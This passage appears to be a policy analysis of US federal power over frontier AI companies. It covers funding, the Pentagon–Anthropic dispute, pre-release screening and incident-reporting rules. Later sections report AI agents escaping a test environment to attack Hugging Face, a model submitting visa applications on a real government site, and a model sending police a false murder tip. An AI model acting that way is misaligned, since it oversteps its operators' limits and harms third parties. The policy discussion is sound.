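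The Manhattan Project and Apollo are a fairer comparison because they also spent heavily on buildings and equipment. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, which the four companies now spend in less than three weeks. Apollo cost roughly $300 billion in today's money over 13 years, or about five months of the companies' spending.

### Customers and capital markets

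Buchanan and Collins offered an explanation in *Foreign Affairs* (November/December 2025) for why companies, rather than the government, built frontier AI. Nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use, so only a government would pay for them. AI companies gained a huge number of users, increased their revenue very fast, and promised to automate valuable work such as programming, so investors supplied sums that would once have required a government. Modern AI also depends on large numbers of computers working together, which companies had already learned to run for their cloud customers. Buchanan discloses that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic, but that interest bears more on the article's proposals for government help than on its account of the past.

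The contrast with the older technologies is slightly overstated, because private firms also took an early interest in space and nuclear power. AT&T paid for the Telstar communications satellite and its launch in 1962, less than five years after Sputnik, and electrical companies wanted reactors while the law still barred them from owning one. But AT&T could buy a launch only because the government had already paid to develop the rocket. Only a state that wanted weapons was willing to pay for the first large rocket or the first plutonium works.

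The timing is a more serious difficulty, because private investment came before most of the customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost ten years after Google bought Hinton's company. Until then, Google and Facebook paid for much of the work out of advertising profits and used the results themselves to rank advertisements, translate text and sort photographs. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, treats internal use as one of four markets for AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. If Google counts as its own customer, the explanation also covers these years.

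That explanation fits OpenAI less well. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. OpenAI had very little revenue at the time, so Microsoft was betting on future customers.

Investors are still funding AI before revenue from customers covers the spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that the four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations, while the others used reserves or raised money. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big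 spenders to announce a cut within six months. Capital markets have provided the money that the government would otherwise have had to provide, but they can withdraw it faster than Congress usually does.

### Doubt, pay, rules and rivals

The government already owned computers suitable for training the first very large language models, so lack of money cannot explain why it did not train them. In 2018 the Energy Department opened Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia graphics processors. The machine that Microsoft built for OpenAI, announced in May 2020, had 10,000. The department divided Summit's time among many scientific projects rather than devoting it to one enormous model.

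OpenAI had bet that language models would keep improving if it gave them more text and computing power. Many experts in companies, universities and government doubted this. DARPA had started a programme on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in 2009. But it funded the field on the scale of university research, and after its Strategic Computing programme it had reason to be wary of larger promises. Doubt is less of an obstacle in a market, because a founder turned down by nine investors can still raise money from a tenth. This is probably the best explanation of why firms led in the years before ChatGPT, when they had few sales to point to.

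Pay made it hard for the government to catch up. In 2016 OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $160,300. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 21 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004 and almost 70 percent in 2020. But high salaries resulted largely from the commercial demand that Buchanan and Collins describe. The government could also hire outside its own pay scale, since contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and their employees are not civil servants.

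Secrecy would have been harder to get around. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study that found 70 percent of top AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. Those who had not become citizens could not normally get a security clearance. The Manhattan Project employed many foreign-born scientists, so a determined government could have made exceptions, but a company did not need any. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI specialists, but Buchanan and Collins write that many lost their jobs or left in 2025.

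Budget and purchasing rules slowed agencies but did not stop them. An agency begins planning its budget about 18 months before the money becomes available, and Nvidia may introduce a new generation of chips in that time. Even so, the Energy Department ordered the Frontier supercomputer, Summit's successor, for about $600 million in 2019 and had it running in 2022. The government can move much faster in an emergency. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, cites Operation Warp Speed, the programme that helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, as evidence that officials can act quickly when they have a clear aim and political support.

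*Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay in Hamiltonian Journal that calls for a national AI consortium, argues that every major American partnership between state and industry began in a geopolitical crisis. Its examples are the Second World War, Sputnik, and Japan's lead in semiconductors in the 1980s. AI had no such crisis in its early years. Even in a crisis, though, the government does not always build the technology itself. In response to Japan's lead, the Pentagon paid half of the $200 million annual budget of Sematech, a research consortium, but the 14 member companies paid the rest and set the agenda.

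In 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI, so the United States has had a rival for most of the time that frontier AI has been in development. The US government responded in October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips. American companies were already ahead in AI by then, whereas in 1942 President Roosevelt could not have bought an atomic bomb from any company.

China's experience also counts against explanations that rest on American pay or purchasing rules. Sullivan describes a Chinese system in which state banks, industrial policy and government purchasing work together. Quartz reports that government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, while private investment in China was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. The Chinese state has money and few legal restraints, yet it has found it easier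 to support firms than to replace them, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build most of the leading Chinese models.

### How much of AI the state made

The state contributed far more than described so far. The Air Force and the National Science Foundation supported early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, which trains a program with rewards. Companies now use it on their largest models. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The Energy Department's laboratories helped develop this technique in the 1990s, when Intel and other companies paid them to work on it.

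Public money is also bringing chip factories to the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and its American expansion began operating in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A 2022 law provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, and the Commerce Department promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion of it. Export controls protect the same industry from competition. Buchanan and Collins consider China's inability to make advanced chips in large quantities its greatest weakness. They argue that American controls have made this weakness worse, and complain that President Trump began to relax the controls in 2025.

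The companies will need the government most for electricity. Buchanan and Collins cite an estimate by Anthropic that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies can pay for power stations, but they depend on others for permits and grid connections. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private data centres, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which once supplied the bomb programme.

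Sullivan's remark that the government had very little to do with AI is true only of the models, which the companies pay for, design and control. The Air Force funded Barto and Sutton's research in the 1980s, but that grant gave it no say over a model that OpenAI trained forty years later.

Buchanan and Collins compare AI with nineteenth-century American railways. Private companies planned and built most of the lines, while the government arranged permits and set safety requirements for brakes and couplings. This help did not make the government the railways' builder, but it did give officials something to bargain with. CNAS suggests attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure, which would apply even to companies that do not need the government as a customer.

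### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the government's own largest AI project, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. According to the Hamiltonian Journal, he called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department leads it and is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one platform for researchers. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double within a decade the productivity and impact of the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on research each year.

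The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals for its Genesis Mission and ended the first year with 297 projects, according to MeriTalk. The last 18, announced in October 2026 in the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), were 12 larger awards and six smaller ones. The larger awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will simulate a fusion machine, and Fermilab will try to cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes.

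About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 70 organisations belong to the mission's consortium. The White House wanted $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much in about six hours. Gil told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He also denied reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

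Some early results look useful. Researchers at Oak Ridge connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that rewrites and tests computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that improvements that might have taken months or years took days. That is one researcher's estimate, and experts still have to check the code. Staff elsewhere have prepared hundreds of scientific datasets for use with AI, but Gil says a huge amount of this work remains.

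The comparison with the Manhattan Project has some institutional basis, since the Energy Department inherited Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratories, but it fails on most other points. General Groves had one product to deliver, and he received several times as much money in real terms, while few members of Congress knew what it was for. Gil has 297 projects, has declined to define success by any single result, and has to persuade Congress every year.

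The two projects also used companies in opposite ways. DuPont ran a government plant to make a material that only the government could own. Genesis scientists run Google's software on a government computer, and Google can sell the same software to anyone. Research teams in the mission usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

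## The government as a customer of the AI companies

In 2017 the Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch, so it started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. Google supplied some of the software. After reporters revealed Google's involvement in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

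Google could easily afford to refuse the Pentagon's work. According to internal e-mails that reporters obtained, its managers expected about $15 million at first and hoped the work would later bring in $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was less than 0.2 percent of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2018. Losing engineers was a bigger worry. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. After Google refused, the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

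### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI tools for military and office work. It had given OpenAI a similar contract in June. Each of the four was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average. The table applies the same yearly sum to all four companies.

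| Company | Annual sales | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion, 2024 accounts | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, run rate in June 2025 | 1% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion, run rate in August 2025 | 2% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion, run rate in February 2026 | 0.7% |
| xAI | $500 million, forecast for 2025 | 20% |

Only Alphabet's figure comes from audited accounts. A run rate is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. It holds only if customers keep spending. The xAI figure is the company's own forecast, as reported in the press. If a company received the whole $200 million in one year, its share would double.

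The government was therefore a minor customer of every company except perhaps xAI, which merged in 2026 with SpaceX, already a large government contractor. Under the same bargaining rule that applied to chipmakers, the other three could refuse a government condition that would seriously harm their other business.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with the model nor block it. Despite the limits, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

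In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

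Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders face uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable, especially since one Pentagon official said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company when they needed an exception. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

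At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

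Hegseth's ban meant that Anthropic stood to lose far more than its contract. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about working with it. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times the yearly value of the contract. Anthropic made this estimate while suing for relief, but the government did not rebut it.

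### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description and that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors all dealings with the company. She also held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries had e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would commit sabotage. Her order blocked both Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

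In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because this law, passed in 2018, covers risks from "any person". The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same events.

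Part of the majority's evidence was weak. The majority cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Judge Lin had found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

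On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's earlier, temporary order was also still open that autumn.

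The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the 2018 law, but it cannot enforce the wider ban. Contractors have to remove Claude from their defence work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, after the ruling, agencies might use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the agencies want to do.

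### The Defense Production Act and other levers

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Trump used it in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors. Hegseth's threat was unusual because he already had the product and wanted to remove a condition on its use.

It is unclear whether the Act would have allowed that. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have answered that Anthropic had already written special terms for military customers, and that the order was for the same software under a different contract. The Pentagon would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic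 retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests, because suppliers may also reject orders for things they do not supply. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on the question.

Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Of the levers in the table, this one came closest to addressing dangers to the public. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

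| Lever | What it can compel | Use on AI companies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | A company must accept defence orders and fill them first | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in 2026 | It may not override a supplier's usual terms |
| Defense Production Act: information | A company must answer official questions | Biden required reports on powerful models | Officials can learn of a danger but not order a remedy |
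| Supply-chain laws | Agencies and contractors must drop a supplier | Hegseth used two against Anthropic | They cover only government work |
| Export controls | A company needs a licence to sell abroad | Chipmakers have needed licences for advanced chips since 2022. Trump dropped a similar rule for AI models in May 2025, before companies had to comply | They do not cover sales to Americans |
| Security clearances | A company must accept vetting of its staff and premises | Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting | Companies need them only for secret work |
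| Federal land, power permits and chip subsidies | A company must meet conditions to receive them | The Energy Department offered four sites for data centres in 2025 | Companies can build on private land |

The government could attach safety conditions to land and power, as CNAS suggests. But states and utilities control many of the necessary approvals, and the Trump administration has mainly used federal land to speed up construction.

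### Does a contract protect anyone else?

Government purchasing has sometimes made products safer for everyone. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys federal vehicles, to set safety standards for the cars it bought. The government bought only a tiny share of American cars, but manufacturers soon added several of the required features to ordinary models too, since this was simpler than building a separate version for one customer. When Congress gave the government power to set safety standards for all new cars in 1966, officials based many of the first national standards on the agency's purchasing requirements.

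Something similar could happen with AI. Claude passed demanding federal security reviews in 2025, and a company that protects its computers well enough for the government may protect its other customers' data the same way. The Pentagon and cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and they might find flaws that matter to everyone. Contract terms can spread through contractors and subcontractors to many firms that never deal directly with the Pentagon.

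The comparison with cars is weak in one important respect, because an AI company can cheaply make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. In the commercial version, safeguards could detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and its terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had good reasons to want these differences, but they mean that a safety term in its contract need not change what the company sells to the public.

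The government may also want the opposite of what would protect the public. Everyone in a car wants the brakes to work, but the Pentagon used its influence over Anthropic to remove restrictions and complained about a model that refused requests. A model that refuses too little is dangerous because it can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If Claude is unpredictable for the military, it is also unpredictable for a hospital or a bank. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than other companies' models. Yet the supply-risk designation removed Anthropic from defence work and left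 Claude and its competitors on sale to everyone else.

The government's leverage over how it may use a model gives it very little influence over the risks to other people. If Anthropic had accepted all the Pentagon's contract terms, the public would still have been using the same Claude. Purchasing can help when all customers get the same product and want the same protection, as with the security of a company's servers. It does not help much with misuse by other customers, or with a model that acts against its users' wishes.

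The government learned about one such risk without buying anything. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, before giving anyone outside the company access. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and no federal law required the briefing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited press reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos around then.

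## Who answers for the risks of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Federal officials have learned most of what they know about frontier models from what companies volunteered, as Anthropic did with its briefing on Mythos. In July 2023 President Biden persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, to promise to test their models before release, let outside experts look for flaws and guard the models against theft. Eight more companies made the same promises that September. No agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises, though a company that broke one risked bad publicity and perhaps a complaint from the FTC for deceiving the public.

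In his executive order of 30 October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to add a legal duty (Federal Register, 2023). He told the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, the ownership and protection of their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's answers), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

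Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report the clusters' locations. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the reporting threshold for models, and real training runs take longer. Officials could therefore learn about a new cluster before anyone had trained a model on it.

Officials could read these reports, but the order gave them no right to test a model themselves or delay its release. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Mondaq notes. Unlike the launch licences of 1984, AI reporting had no statute to keep it in force without the order.

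### The institute inside NIST

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for regulation. He kept the voluntary tests but focused them on foreign models and on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

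On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

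Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre is too small to get more money without a powerful patron. Both may be right, but neither more money nor more independence would let the centre test a model without its owner's consent. Federal car-safety officials, by contrast, can buy any car, crash-test it and write binding standards based on the results.

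### Screening models before release

In spring 2026 the administration became more interested in testing. Mondaq attributes the change to new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trump planned to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS News, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June.

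The screening rests on that document, Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's hacking ability with a classified threshold.
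2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to repair their own systems before the public gets it.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design the scheme but does not bind the companies. Trump described the framework as voluntary and said nothing in that section authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify.

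In August an official announced that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that the public did not know which models it covered.

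Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could use a published test of hacking ability to stay just below the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review such models, but proposes publishing the level of ability that triggers a review and keeping the test secret. Export officials once did much the same with the length of encryption keys.

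De Mooy also describes a much stronger power the government used that summer, when an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, which may be why the order had such a wide effect. If so, the Commerce Department can stop a model, at least for a while. But Congress wrote the export law to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to protect Americans from the technology, and it exempted most decisions under that law from the usual court review. A company that knows officials can stop its models has reason to join a voluntary scheme.

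### Who found out first

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) entered computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. The best-known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

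Other companies then reported incidents of their own. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says these reports often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the problem.

One of Anthropic's cases illustrates the delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to practise filling in a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself told the government and published the episode in October.

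In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. It sent the tip in July, but Anthropic didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay. Most of it came before Anthropic noticed, so a rule requiring companies to report promptly after discovery would have helped only a little. To shorten the delay much further, the company would also have needed to watch its tests more closely.

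No federal agency appears to have detected any of these three incidents first, even the one on a federal website. The government responded mainly in the autumn. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies. On 9 October the White House's new task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. A week later NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary advice on handling incidents.

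The agencies' advice contains the first federal definition of this kind of failure. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or security measures its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies treat an event differently if an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, because the model was then following somebody's instructions. They also ask companies to report near misses, keep logs that nobody can alter, and find the cause before they restart the system.

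Hoefer points out that the more candid an AI incident report is about what engineers knew and when, the more it helps both other developers and anyone who wants to sue. In aviation, the NTSB's finding of probable cause cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Congress has not given AI incident reports similar protection.

### The accord of 29 September

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee both. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord says that turning these steps into law may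 make sense "over time".

The companies promised more in 2026 than in 2023, agreeing for the first time to outside audits of their controls. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will check compliance. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

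### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times reports that Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

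The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due around 12 February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risks, including how to keep models under control and who is accountable for them. According to the White House, members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

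Under the charter, the Force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Michael is designing the reporting system. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to make reporting mandatory and said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". The Force had warned that it would not tolerate late notification, but did not name a penalty.

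By its 12 November meeting, the Force was discussing incentives more than penalties, but accounts differ on who would get liability relief. Bloomberg's report, carried in Arabic in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, says officials asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for the companies attacked using AI, not for those that build it. CNA's account, based on an official statement, is closer to Geller's, since it refers to banks, power companies and similar firms coming forward without fear of legal consequences. Relief for a hospital whose defences failed, for example, would still leave the AI developer liable.

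The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Its leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's functions, which include coordinating criminal and civil cases, setting enforcement priorities and advising on legislation that avoids burdensome regulation. The task force also takes over the work of a unit that Attorney General Pam Bondi set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court.

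The department says it targets foreign governments, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or break other laws. A break-in by an AI agent acting on its own is harder to prosecute, because the main federal computer crime law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break in, and perhaps nobody intended it. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence.

### The powers each body has

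The table compares the main federal bodies on the four powers of a risk owner and the duty to answer to Congress.

| Body | Inspect | Set rules | Stop | Respond | Answer to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | If the company agrees | Voluntary guidance only | No | Can study a failure if the company cooperates | Yes, through the Commerce Department |
| NSA, under the June order | If the company agrees | Decides which models count as covered | No | Has expert staff but no authority over the companies | Yes, mostly in secret |
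| Commerce Department, under export law | Can demand records on exports | Yes, for exports | Yes, for exports | Can tighten or lift controls | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Recommends them | No | Coordinates other agencies | No duty in law |
| Justice Department unit | During an investigation | No | Only through a court | Can prosecute or sue | Yes, through the attorney general |
| FTC | During an investigation | Mostly through orders against one company | Usually through a court | Can sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | Yes |

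The bodies in the table that have compulsory powers received them for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers from deception. The Force, the only body set up to consider the whole technology, has no powers of its own, and the next president could easily abolish it. CNA calls it "a group of advisers". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

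Some of the same officials also want to use the technology. Hegseth and Michael run a department that buys frontier models and includes the NSA, which decides which models to screen. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The officials have expertise and security clearances that the FTC lacks, but as customers they may accept risks to other people to get a more capable product.

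### What three states require

U.S. states have gone further than the federal government. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour reporting limit, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors.

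These laws might not have covered the summer's incidents. Under California's law as passed in 2025, an agent's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical incident only if the agent causes death or injury, or deceives the developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Twenty incomplete visa forms would probably not qualify. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident fits those incidents better, but no company has to follow it.

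### A new Congress

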